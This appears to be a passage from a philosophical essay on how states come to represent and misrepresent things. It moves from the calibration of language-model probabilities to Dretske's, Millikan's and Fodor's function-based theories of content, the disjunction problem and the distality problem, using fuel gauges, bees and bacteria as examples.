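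Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and mostly overconfident, which agrees with what Michael and colleagues found in commercial models. Calibration also depends on the kind of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model: one with only pretraining, one trained further to imitate good answers, and one with an additional stage of training on preferences between answers. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

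Models were also poorly calibrated when they reasoned in writing before answering mathematics problems. Those with only pretraining were underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often led the alternatives by only a modest margin. For example, if the right answer came up in 30 of 50 attempts at every problem, the model's confidence would be 60% and its accuracy 100%. Because a model is miscalibrated when its accuracy exceeds its confidence, it can become better at a task and worse calibrated on it at the same time.

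### Why fitting text produces calibration

Pretraining minimises the average *loss*. For each token in the training text, the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to that token coming next. The loss is therefore small when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 70% and "False" 30% after each of a large set of statements, but "True" follows only 60% of them in the text. The model's average loss on these statements is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. If it gave "True" 60% and "False" 40% instead, the average would be −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.673. The model could therefore lower its loss by giving 60% whenever it now gives 70%, without learning anything new about any of the statements.

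Kalai and colleagues put the point in terms of rescaling. For two options, let q be the probability that the model gives to "True" and f the frequency with which "True" follows. Multiply the weight on "True" by a factor s, and then divide both weights by their sum so that they again add up to 1. The new probability of "True" is sq / (sq + 1 − q), and the average loss becomes

L(s) = −f ln(sq) − (1 − f) ln(1 − q) + ln(sq + 1 − q).

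The slope of this function at s = 1, where the model is unchanged, is q − f. In the example the slope is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. If q were below f, a slightly larger s would lower it. At a minimum no small change lowers the loss, so the slope must be zero and the probability must equal the frequency. Training thus matches the model's probabilities to the frequencies, as the mechanic matches the labels to the counts.

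The argument applies even to a poor model, as long as rescaling its probabilities would bring no further gain. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model with no knowledge of the language could pass their version of the test by giving every possible text the same probability. A calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days, and a date drawn from that spread will almost always be wrong. They conclude that fitting text leads pretrained models to produce falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

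Calibration about the meanings of whole answers needs a further argument, which Nakkiran and colleagues partly supply. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if it can gain nothing from rules such as "whenever the confidence in the most common answer is 70%, make every wording of that answer less likely". They then assume, as plausible but unproved, that pretraining leaves no such gain that the model could easily learn.

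How easily a model can learn such a rule depends on how it writes. It produces one token at a time, so to make answers that mean Paris less likely, it must first adjust the probability of an opening such as "It's" or "The". This requires an estimate, before the first token, of how likely the model is to answer Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available at each point in the answer, a small addition to the model can carry out the rule.

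This explanation predicts which models will be calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on five Qwen models. They trained a small add-on to each model to predict, from a school mathematics problem alone, what answers the model would give and how often, whether or not those answers were right. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on's predictions were close. The predictions were poor mainly where the model reasoned in writing first, since a model usually has no estimate of its final answer until it has done the reasoning. The test supports the explanation better than evidence of calibration alone would, because the explanation also predicts where calibration fails.

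Another condition is that the loss is at a minimum on new text as well as on the training text, since a model that has memorised its examples can be overconfident about everything else. Nakkiran and colleagues think that language models usually meet this condition because developers stop training before the loss on new text starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

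The training also has to use this loss, or another that makes the true frequency the best number to give. Rewards for single answers do not meet this condition. Wagner and Abend (2026) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that a model maximises such a reward by putting all its probability on the highest-reward answer, although developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model. Training a model to imitate selected answers uses the same loss as pretraining, which fits the result for the three Mistral models.

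A small remaining error in single tokens can matter in a long text because the model takes its own output as input for the next step. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models (2025)* describes earlier work in which models' uncertainty about each next token started at the right level but rose as the text grew. Good calibration on one-word answers is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on claims late in an essay.

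### From the text to the facts

The loss rewards a model for matching frequencies in its training text. If "True" follows 70% of a class of statements in that text but only half of those statements are true, a model that gives "True" a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated to the text but overconfident by 20 percentage points about the facts. More training on the same text would not help. The explanation extends to correctness only if we also assume that the questions resemble what the model was trained on and that the answers in that text are usually right.

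Strictly, the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues covers only questions drawn from the same source as the training text. They suppose that pretraining text is so large and varied that a model behaves as if it had trained on ordinary quiz questions and school mathematics, where the expected answer is also the correct one. They would not expect the same of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues likewise note that models reproduce factual errors from their training text. The good results above come from questions on which the text and the truth mostly agree, so they cannot show whether the probabilities would match the text or the truth where the two differ.

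Text can also mislead without containing a false statement. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Their main example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. People write about it mostly when it lands heads, so 80% of the reports mention heads. A model that matches the text should give "heads" 80%. A model trained to guess the next toss correctly as often as possible should give it 100%, because always guessing heads is the best policy. Only a model that estimates the coin's behaviour should give 60%. Each number is right for a different task, so we cannot tell whether 80% is a mistake without knowing what the number is for.

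Wagner and Abend conclude that people who want the probability of an event should ask the model to state it in its answer, or train a separate estimator, rather than take it from the token probabilities. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, instead treats the model, in effect, as an instrument. In Dixon's example, a model given a patient's record assigns "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. When the prompt presents the same facts in other words, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely phrase has changed, but both phrases mean that the case is urgent, and their total probability is still 0.60.

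That total still has to be converted into a probability that the case is urgent. Dixon compares a model's totals with independently known probabilities and fits a conversion rule, which might turn 0.60 into 0.51. The totals are the readings, the known probabilities are the standard, and the converted number is the measurement outcome. As with the thermometer, the user supplies the rule, and applying it doesn't change the model's own probabilities.

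Dixon tested this procedure on market reports and on simulated cases with exactly known probabilities. Its numbers did better than the confidence figures that the same models printed when asked. Rewording the prompt changed the procedure's numbers little, although the order of the evidence still made a difference. These results count against relying on stated probabilities in practice. They do not refute Wagner and Abend's objection to raw token probabilities, since Dixon's method corrects those probabilities.

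Calibration also does not test whether a system's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, a car could have two displays, one for the probability that the tank is empty and one for the probability that it is not. The first always reads 20%. The second uses the needle, and reads 17% when the needle is at E and 98.7% otherwise. Both displays are calibrated, but their probabilities, which should add up to 100%, add up to 37% when the needle is at E and about 119% otherwise.

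*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested language models for this kind of conflict. It used 160 items, such as a pair of sentences where the second might follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. For each of the three possible labels, it asked separately whether the label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sum of the next-token probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of the 480 pairs of questions the model gave "no" the higher probability both times. When the model stated its probabilities in words and figures, the average difference was 0.122. For Jev, a commercial model trained specifically to return calibrated probabilities, it was 0.064. On this test, unlike Dixon's, stated probabilities were more consistent than token probabilities. Asking only whether each label applied would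 have revealed none of these conflicts, however many questions were included.

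## Finding a function that makes error possible

Neither a gauge's statistics nor its probability calibration gives a reason to call a single reading wrong. Dretske looked for that reason in functions. On his view, a gauge with a stuck float misrepresents the tank because it still has the function of tracking the fuel. An explanation of misrepresentation must then explain where functions come from and how they give states content. Dretske tried three such explanations between 1981 and 1988.

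### Content from learning

In his summary of the 1981 book, Dretske begins with maps. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place because mapmakers use that type of symbol to carry that information. If a careless mapmaker puts a patch where there is no water, the patch carries no information about water. It still means that there is water there, because its content comes from the function of that type of symbol.

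Nobody assigns functions to structures in a brain, so Dretske proposed that these structures acquire their functions through learning. Adults teach a child what a bird is by showing the child birds and other things and correcting the child's answers. If the teaching succeeds, some structure in the child's brain comes to respond to the information that a thing is a bird. When the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds. The child therefore represents the airplane as a bird and so has a false belief.

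This proposal needs a line between the period when a structure gets its content and the later period when it can be wrong. Fodor (1984) objected in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* that there is no principled place to draw it. A child does not stop practising a word and start using it in earnest at any particular moment. The vagueness matters because this line has to separate truth from falsehood. If learning ended on Monday night, calling an airplane a bird on Monday would help fix the meaning of "bird", but doing so on Tuesday would be a mistake.

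Robert Cummins adds, in *Covariance II* and the chapters after it, that creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If so, there may be no period when the structure carried the information in Dretske's strict sense, which requires a probability of 1. Both critics also point out that the account covers only what a creature has learned, so it cannot explain how an innate representation could be false.

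Fodor's main objection would apply even if training had a sharp end. Suppose a whistle marks the end of training, the child has made no mistakes until then, and the child calls the first airplane to appear afterwards a "bird". An airplane during training would have had the same effect. The information a structure carries depends on what would trigger it as well as on what has triggered it, so the training linked the structure to birds or airplanes, and the child is right to call the airplane a "bird". One could reply that the teacher would have corrected the child, but then the teacher's intention to reward only birds fixes the content, and a theory of how physical states come to be about things cannot begin with a teacher who already has thoughts about birds.

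### Content from the function of indicating

Dretske's 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" stated the idea in terms of functions and did not restrict it to learning. Feser (2010) recounts its example of a faulty doorbell. If the bell rings when nobody has pressed the button, the ringing means, in the natural sense, only that current is flowing in the circuit. People still say the ring wrongly signals that someone pressed the button, because a doorbell's function is to indicate when someone is pressing it.

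The natural meaning of a ring can also change while the bell stays the same. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, quotes Dretske's remark that a ring means a visitor partly because squirrels and woodpeckers do not usually press doorbells. If doorbells were made of nuts, a ring would no longer be a natural sign of a visitor. But people might keep using the bell to announce visitors, and by that standard a ring caused by a squirrel would be false.

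Dretske called this second kind of meaning functional. Applied to a fuel gauge, the definition that Cummins reports comes to this: a needle at the midpoint functionally means that the tank is half full if

- the needle's function is to indicate how much fuel is in the tank, and
- it performs this function partly by standing at the midpoint when the tank is half full.

Neither condition requires the needle to indicate anything now, so a needle stuck at the midpoint still means "half full". Dependence without a function is not enough for representation. In Cummins's example, sunburn depends on exposure to ultraviolet light but does not represent it, because sunburn does not have the function of tracking exposure.

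People give doorbells and gauges their functions and set the standard of error. Slater describes a watch that has stopped at 1:37. At 2:48 it is wrong for someone who needs to get to a class, but a detective who wants to know when the watch stopped can read the right answer from the same hands. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), David Papineau explains that the users' own thoughts cannot get their content this way, because if mental states got their truth conditions from interpreters, the interpreters' own mental states would need interpreters too, and so on without end.

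Dretske therefore looked for functions that nobody had assigned, and suggested that they come from biological needs. His example was a bacterium that uses internal magnets to swim away from oxygen, which is poisonous to it. It is hard to say exactly what the magnets have the function of indicating, but no designer or user gave them that function.

### Symbols, gauges and natural systems

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske sorted representational systems into three types. *The Nature of Consciousness* summarises them as symbols that cannot indicate anything on their own, signs that depend causally on what they indicate but get their functions from people, and natural systems whose functions do not come from people.

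A dashboard note that reads "half full" belongs to the first type. The ink does not depend on the fuel, so the note is only as accurate as the person who wrote it. A fuel gauge belongs to the second type. Its needle already depends on the fuel through the float and the wiring, and people use this dependence when they give the needle its function. This limits which functions they can give it. A driver could decide that the needle will stand for tyre pressure, but it still would not depend on the pressure. Instead of being a sign of the pressure, the needle would be a very unreliable symbol of it.

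A thermometer is also of the second type. The length of its column depends on temperature by physical law, and people have given it the function of indicating air temperature. Fodor contrasts it with a coin in his pocket. Metal expands when it warms, so the coin's diameter depends on the temperature of both the air and his body. One could say that the coin represents air temperature and body heat makes it misrepresent, or that it represents body temperature and the air makes it misrepresent, but nothing favours either description. For a thermometer, the function of measuring air temperature determines which description is correct.

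On the dial from the calibration example, where a mechanic painted "83% empty" over the E, the needle's position is a sign that depends on the fuel, and the figure is a symbol that the mechanic chose after counting cases. A developer can also assign a function to a next-token probability by displaying it beside each answer as the chance that the answer is true. The probability then has a standard to meet and represents something for the model's users, much as the Weather Rock does for visitors to the club, but this does not show that it represents anything for the model.

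Dretske's main examples of natural systems were animals that learn by reward. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain his account with a rat in a box where pressing a lever brings food only while a light is on. Some state in the rat's brain already occurs when the light is on, but at first it doesn't make the rat press the lever. After enough rewards, the state comes to cause pressing because it indicates the light. According to Dretske, the state then acquires the function of indicating the light, and so represents the light as being on.

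A thermostat is similar, except that an engineer connects its metal strip to the switch. Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause in such a device. Suppose a thermostat opens a garage door on a hot day. The *triggering* cause of this opening is that heat bent the strip and closed a circuit. The *structuring* cause explains why someone wired the thermostat to the door. For example, the owner may have found that opening the door cools the house. Dretske held that what a state indicates matters to behaviour as a structuring cause, because it explains why the state is connected to one movement rather than another.

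This improves on the 1981 account because content no longer depends on everything that would trigger the state. Even if a flash of sunlight would have triggered the rat's state during training, pressing the lever then would have brought no food, so the flash would not have helped to establish the connection. The reward takes the place of the teacher in the earlier account, but has no intentions. *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (Richardson 1996) gives the example of a cat that runs to its dish when it hears food being poured. If the sound of marbles being poured triggers the same internal state, the state is in error, because it came to control the cat's running through its connection with food.

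Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, objects that Dretske relies on an intuitive grasp of what a function is and never analyses the concept. Without an analysis, we cannot tell whether a connection established by learning gives a state a function, or exactly what that function is.

### Which functions permit malfunction

A function can explain error only if an item can have the function without performing it. Larry Wright proposed in 1973, roughly, that an item has the function of doing something if it is there because it does that thing. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but they exist because they pump, so only pumping is their function. Read literally, though, this analysis would not cover a heart that has never been able to pump, because such a heart is not there as a result of anything it does.

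Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided this difficulty by basing an item's function on what earlier items of its type did. On Neander's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an organ's function is to do what organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that caused natural selection to favour the genes for the organ. Philosophers call this a *selected-effect* function. A defective heart has the function of pumping, even if it cannot pump, because earlier hearts did.

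The relevant history has to be fairly recent. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that natural selection favoured for flight, but flying is not their function. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* therefore describes the usual definition as one that bases function on recent selection. Selection can continue after a trait has become universal, because it still removes harmful mutations as they arise, but it requires some variation. One proposal is that a trait that has not varied for a time keeps its function as long as it remains useful.

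Such functions may also come from processes other than natural selection. Dretske relied on conditioning, and Justin Garson argues that a process need only keep some items and discard others, even if it does not copy them. On that view, a brain that keeps some connections between cells and loses others could give functions to the ones that remain. Millikan also allows a new item to derive a function from the mechanism that produced it. This helps explain how the first fuel gauge could have a function without any predecessors, since its maker had a purpose for it.

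Cummins proposed a different analysis in 1975. An item's *causal-role* function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's function is to pump because pumping is its contribution to the body's capacity to circulate nutrients and oxygen. An engineer can find such functions by taking a device apart, without knowing its history. But if a function is something an item can do, then a fuel gauge with a stuck float no longer has the function of indicating fuel, so it cannot be said to fail at that function.

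Defenders of causal-role functions reply either that biology does not need malfunction in this sense or that an item malfunctions if it does not do what is typical of its type. On the second view, a single stuck gauge malfunctions because most gauges of the same model move. But if a manufacturing fault made nine gauges in ten stick, sticking would be typical of the model, and the few gauges that work would be abnormal. One could compare gauges of every model instead, but then whether a gauge malfunctions depends on which items one counts as the same type.

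| Kind of function | What gives an item this function | Can it have the function when it cannot perform it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | The purposes of makers or users | Yes |
| Selected-effect | What earlier items of its type did that explains why selection favoured them | Yes |
| From learning | What led learning to keep the item or connect it to behaviour | Yes |
| Causal-role | What the item can contribute to a capacity of its system | No |
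| Causal-role, with a statistical standard | What typical items of its type contribute | Yes, as long as most of them work |

Feser objects that if nature contains no purposes, as materialists hold, they can speak of natural functions only figuratively, and a figure of speech cannot explain how anything misrepresents. The usual answer is that a selected-effect function is a fact about the past and implies nothing about what ought to happen. Saying that a heart is supposed to pump means only that hearts were selected for pumping. This is enough to explain malfunction, but it leaves open whether functions are enough to explain content, since hearts have functions but do not represent anything.

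### Millikan's producers and consumers

In Millikan's theory, one system, the *producer*, makes a representation, and another, the *consumer*, acts on it. The theory gives the main role to the consumer. Her standard example is the honeybee dance. A bee that has found flowers dances in the hive, and the orientation of its dance corresponds to the direction of the flowers. The dancer is the producer, and the bees that watch the dance and fly off in the corresponding direction are the consumers.

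Cummins, who calls consumers interpreters, sets out how the theory assigns a content to the dance.

1. Find the consumers' function, which is what past consumers did that explains why there are more of them now. Bees that followed dances brought back food.
2. Consider the cases in which they performed this function in the way that accounts for their survival. Millikan calls these Normal cases, with a capital letter because they need not be usual.
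3. Ask which condition explains the success in those cases. It is that there were flowers in the direction that corresponded to the dance.
4. That condition is the content. The dance is true if there are flowers in that direction, and false if there are not.

A bee's success also requires enough light, calm weather and the absence of predators, but the dance does not mean that there are no predators. Cummins explains why by comparing the case to a pendulum. The time of one full swing is T = 2π√(l/g), where l is the pendulum's length and g is the strength of gravity. Friction and air resistance also affect a real pendulum, but we treat them as corrections to this formula. Similarly, flowers explain why following dances was worthwhile, while calm weather and the absence of predators only meant that nothing interfered.

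On Millikan's theory, a representation must have succeeded sometimes in the past, but not at any particular rate. If only one dance in ten led to flowers, the other nine would have been false, but the tendency to follow dances could still have spread among bees if the food from the one successful trip outweighed the losses from the rest. Dretske has more difficulty allowing this because, as Cummins points out, he holds that a state can have the function of indicating something only if it would do so reliably under good conditions.

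The same reasoning applies to a fuel gauge, with the driver as consumer and the driver's purposes in place of natural selection. Drivers heed the E because stopping for fuel prevents a breakdown when the tank is nearly empty. E therefore represents an empty tank, even though it was right only about 28% of the time in the earlier example, where the tank was empty only 2% of the time. E represents an empty tank even if a loose connection sends the needle there more reliably than an empty tank does, because buying fuel does not fix a loose connection. Usher's statistical conditions gave the wrong result in that case, and considering the consumer corrects it.

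### Malfunction without error, and error without malfunction

When the driver judges that a gauge is wrong, the driver could mean that the device is faulty or that its reading is incorrect. Usually both are true or neither is, but it is possible for only one to be true. Suppose the needle points to the midpoint in each of the following cases.

| | The tank is half full | The tank is not half full |
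|---|---|---|
| **Gauge in good order** | Level road: no malfunction and no error | Sloping road, tank a quarter full: error without malfunction |
| **Float stuck** | The level happens to match: malfunction without error | Tank nearly empty: malfunction and error |

On the sloping road, the float, wiring and needle all work as their makers intended, but the reading is false because the slope has shifted the fuel in the tank. In a similar example from Cummins, a fuel gauge misrepresents a tank full of water as full of fuel.

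When a float sticks at the midpoint and the tank happens to be half full, the gauge is broken but its reading is correct. The needle would point to the midpoint whatever the level, so it is not performing its function and does not indicate that the tank is half full. It still represents the tank as half full, and a driver who relies on it will be right by luck.

The gauge's function, which comes from its purpose or history, determines what a reading must match to be correct. Whether the reading does match depends on the state of the tank, which does not come from the gauge's purpose or history. It would therefore be a mistake to define error as malfunction, or even as failure to perform a function.

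The distinction helps with a worry that Fodor raises about theories of this kind. If a mechanism's function is to produce a state only when some condition holds, then whenever the mechanism functions normally, the condition holds and the state is true. False beliefs could then arise only when something had gone wrong in the believer. But people often form false beliefs when nothing is wrong with them, for example when they see a convincing fake. One can reply that such a person is like the gauge on the slope, which has nothing wrong inside it but is in unfavourable circumstances.

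This reply must say which circumstances are favourable without defining them as those in which the state is true. For a gauge, one can consult the designer's specification, which might require a level road. For an animal, Millikan would look to the circumstances in which its ancestors' responses succeeded. These are facts about the past that one can describe without first saying what the animal's state represents.

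### Objections to deriving content from function

In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with biological function does not produce representation, although parts of its failure suggest a better theory. An animal that flees from suspicious sounds illustrates a difficulty with the combination. Suppose it hears 1,000 sounds, 50 of them made by predators. Its alarm goes off for 49 of those 50 and for 190 of the 950 harmless sounds. Fleeing uses one unit of energy, while staying put when there is a predator does as much harm as losing 100 units.

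| Policy | Times it flees | Predators it fails to flee | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flee | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Always flee | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee when the alarm goes off | 239 | 1 | 339 |

Selection would favour the alarm over either alternative, even though a predator is present on only 49 of the 239 occasions when it goes off, or about 21%. In Dretske's strict sense, the alarm has never indicated predators. Selection therefore cannot have favoured it for indicating them, so the alarm cannot have acquired that function in this way.

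Dretske could reply that selection favoured the alarm because it indicates that the probability of a predator has risen from 5% to 21%. But then, as with the gauge's readings at E, that information would be true even when there was no predator, so the 190 false alarms would not be errors. Millikan's theory provides a better answer. Fleeing helped only when there was a predator, so the alarm represents a predator and is false 190 times out of 239. This answer requires us to stop identifying content with what a state reliably indicates.

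Tyler Burge makes a different objection in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He argues that biological functions concern practical success, such as survival and reproduction, while representation concerns accuracy, which is a different standard. An animal that flees from a harmless sound may lose almost nothing, but its alarm was still false. An accurate perception of food can lead an animal into a trap. Similarly, a driver who misreads the fuel level may still reach a filling station, and one who reads it correctly may stop for fuel and miss a ferry. If accuracy were simply practical success, it would make no sense to call these successes inaccurate or these failures accurate.

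Millikan's theory distinguishes accuracy from success on a particular occasion, so it gives the right answer in these cases. A harmless false alarm is still false, because the condition that explained past successes is absent. Burge could accept this and still object that the theory makes accuracy matter only because it was once useful, whereas scientists who study perception treat accuracy as a standard in its own right and explain how perceptual systems meet it. This objection is stronger against the claim that function explains what accuracy is than against using function to find out what a state is about. The issue hardly arises for a gauge, because its users want accuracy and have made that its function.

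Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that selection gives organisms functions, including functions of responding to particular things, but they deny that these functions give content to any state. A frog's mechanism for catching flies may fail, yet on their view the failed response is no more false than a failed heart is. They reserve content for language and for creatures that have learned to use it. *Radicalizing Enactivism?* replies that the dispute then becomes merely verbal, because cognitive scientists apply the word "representation" to states with the functions that Dretske and Millikan describe, and could use another word if Hutto and Myin object to that one.

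That reply is too quick because, as the example of the heart shows, something can malfunction without misrepresenting anything. A better reply is that a bee dance or a gauge has a range of states that correspond to different conditions elsewhere, and a heart does not. Each orientation of the dance corresponds to a different direction, and the watching bees do well when they fly towards the flowers. Whether a particular dance matches the location of the flowers therefore helps to explain whether the bees find food. Somebody might still refuse to call a mismatch "false", but that would not affect the explanation. This defence does limit the theory to systems in which the match matters to a consumer.

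The last objection concerns an accidental replica. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling an exact physical copy of him. The copy would walk and talk as he does, but it would have no ancestors, no education and no maker. On theories that derive functions from history, its organs have no functions when it first appears, so none of its states represent anything. When it seems to recognise a friend, it has no thoughts about the friend. Many people find this impossible to believe, since the copy would do everything that Davidson would do.

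Defenders of these theories mostly accept the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they usually aim to discover the real nature of content, as chemists did for water. On this approach, people can recognise thoughts in everyday life without being experts on what thoughts are, just as they could recognise water without being experts on its composition. If functions can come from learning, the replica also may not lack content for long, because its states could begin to acquire functions as soon as some of its responses brought rewards and others did not.

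The verdict is easier to accept for instruments. Suppose that lightning in a scrapyard assembles a copy of a car, and that a needle on its dashboard stays at the midpoint whatever the fuel level. Nobody built the needle to track the fuel and nobody has ever relied on it, so there is no reason to call it broken or its position wrong. Once somebody buys the car and starts to rely on the needle, it has a function and can misrepresent, although it has not changed physically. Causal-role functions would avoid the unwelcome result about Davidson's copy, because they depend only on what a thing can do now. But anyone who adopts them needs another explanation of how a needle that cannot move can misrepresent the fuel level.

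## Deciding which of several things a state is about

A working fuel gauge on a sloping road can be wrong about the amount of fuel while correctly indicating the height of its float. Drivers use the gauge to find out how much fuel they have, so the fuel is the standard for judging it, but nobody sets a standard for a state in an animal's brain. Such a state may have the function of indicating something, but whether it is ever wrong depends on what it is supposed to indicate. The same question arises for a language model's probabilities, which might be about text or about facts.

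### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory, which Fodor called the crude causal theory, is that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose that cats usually cause a certain belief in Joan, but one evening a small fox causes it. Intuitively, Joan has mistaken a fox for a cat. But on this theory, anything that causes the belief becomes part of its content, so the belief means something like "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that every would-be error becomes a truth in this way. Fodor named this the *disjunction problem*, because a claim of the form "A or B" is a disjunction. Similarly, if a loose connection can send a fuel gauge's needle to E, E would mean that the tank is empty or the connection is loose.

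Ignoring causes that operate only by chance does not help, because people can make the same mistake regularly. In *Covariance II*, Cummins gives the example of someone who always mistakes shrews for mice, so that shrews reliably cause the state we want to call a thought about mice. Fodor for a time favoured counting only what would cause the state in ideal conditions. But we would need to know what a state is about before we could say which conditions are ideal, since bright light is good for recognising cats and bad for recognising stars.

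Another option is to require only that a belief correlate positively with what it is about. Sober, Shapiro and Roche say in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that this obviously allows for error, since a positive correlation need not be perfect. Suppose Joan sees 1,000 animals, including 200 cats and 50 small foxes, and forms the same belief 100 times, in response to 95 of the cats and 5 of the foxes. The belief raises the probability that the animal is a cat from 20% to 95%, so it can be about cats and be false five times. But it also raises the probability that the animal is a cat or a small fox, from 25% to 100%, so correlation alone doesn't determine which of the two the belief is about. Sober and his colleagues appeal to natural selection to choose between them, and identify circumstances in which it would lead organisms to form the narrower belief,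 about cats alone.

### Bacteria and frogs

Dretske's magnetic bacteria raise a different difficulty. Their internal magnets, called magnetosomes, line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) explains that the field lines slope, so swimming along them takes the bacteria down to the mud. The mud contains little oxygen, which is poisonous to them. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may follow its field upwards and die.

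Whether this is a mistake depends on how we describe the magnets' function, even though it seems to be a mistake that has nothing to do with human purposes. If their function is to indicate where there is oxygen-free water, they misrepresented its location. If it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so correctly, and the bacteria died because the field no longer led to the mud. Natural selection doesn't settle which description is right, because the magnets led earlier bacteria to oxygen-free water by lining them up with the field.

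Philosophers call this the *distality problem*. Whenever a state depends on something far away, or *distal*, it also depends on nearer, or *proximal*, links in the same causal chain. A person who sees a chair across a room represents a solid object, not the light it reflects, or they would not try to sit on it. A theory of content has to explain why. Adding a second detector does not solve the problem. If the bacteria could also sense light, a sceptic could say their state indicates "a field in this direction or dim light".

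A state's content can remain open even after we settle whether it is about something near or far along the causal chain. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and most such things near a pond are flies, which feed it. Even if the frog's visual state is about an object in the air and not the light in its eye, it might represent that object as a fly, as food or as a small, dark, moving thing. If the frog snaps at an inedible pellet, the state is false on the first two readings and true on the last. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Marc Artiga calls uncertainty about which link in the causal chain a state represents horizontal, and uncertainty about which of a single object's properties it represents vertical.

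Function alone cannot remove the vertical kind, because selection favours a trait for a series of effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, antelopes evolve a form of haemoglobin that takes up more oxygen. This lets them climb higher to better pasture, and so live longer. Each effect helps to explain why the trait spread, so each could count as its function.

### Learning and dependence

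Dretske's own solution, proposed in 1986, was that a creature can represent something distant only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. An animal might learn to recognise a predator by its shape, later by its smell, and later still by the warning calls of birds. No fixed list of nearby stimuli covers everything that could come to trigger the animal's alarm, so the alarm's function must be to indicate the predator. Bacteria cannot learn in this way, so Dretske did not count their fatal swim as a clear case of misrepresentation.

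That conclusion may be acceptable for bacteria, but this account, like Dretske's 1981 account, does not allow innate states to be false. It is also unclear whether learning solves the problem. At any moment an animal has learned only a limited number of routes, and one could say that its state represents whatever is on the list so far and that this content changes as the list grows. Slater likewise argues that Dretske's appeal to learning does not account for the possibility of error.

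Peter Schulte has proposed a related condition, that a constancy mechanism must produce the state. Such a mechanism keeps a representation steady while the stimulation varies. For example, a snake seems to stay the same size even as its image on the retina grows. Justin Garson replies in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that Schulte's proposal is at its core a narrower version of Dretske's solution, and that Schulte gives no argument for narrowing it.

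Fodor proposed a test that needs neither learning nor history. Shrews cause thoughts about mice only because they look like mice. If mice did not cause these thoughts, shrews would not either. But if someone learned to tell the animals apart, mice would still cause the thoughts and shrews would not. The link from shrews to the thought therefore depends on the link from mice, but not the reverse. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*, and held that a state represents the cause whose link to the state the other causes' links depend on. By this test, the thought is about mice and is false when a shrew causes it.

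Cummins objects that the asymmetry comes from changing the rules between the two comparisons. Mice and shrews both produce a mousy look, which produces the thought.

- If we stop mice from causing the thought by breaking the link between the look and the thought, shrews stop causing it too, as Fodor needs. If we do it by changing how mice look, perhaps through a disfiguring disease, shrews carry on as before.
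- If we stop shrews from causing the thought by changing how they look to us, mice carry on, as Fodor needs. If we do it by breaking the link between the look and the thought, mice stop too.

So Fodor must break the chain after the look in one comparison and before it in the other. Cummins admits that the definition could require this, but doubts that it would then still explain why the thought is about mice.

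He also describes a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she practises on shrews, and she would not recognise a mouse if she saw one. She would not train on shrews if the tribe did not want mice, and without the shrews she would have no connection with mice at all. Each connection depends on the other, yet she is trying to catch a mouse. Fodor answers that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. Cummins finds this answer ad hoc.

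Fodor's test also tends to favour nearer causes over more distant ones. A magnetic field turns a bacterium's magnets and oxygen-free water does not, so on a causal theory the field is the better candidate for what the magnets represent, and the bar magnet causes no error. Flies trigger the frog's state through patterns of light. The right pattern on a screen would trigger the state even if flies did not, but flies could not trigger it without the light, so by this test the state seems to represent the light.

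### Consumers, producers and tasks

Millikan's theory gives the opposite result. It holds that a state's content depends on what the systems that use it needed when they succeeded in the past. The parts of a bacterium that drive it forward kept its ancestors alive only when the magnets pointed towards oxygen-free water, so the magnets' alignment represents where that water is, and the bar magnet causes a misrepresentation. The frog's state represents food rather than light, because its prey-catching system evolved because it fed frogs, and light does not feed them. The theory therefore assigns distal contents without appealing to learning.

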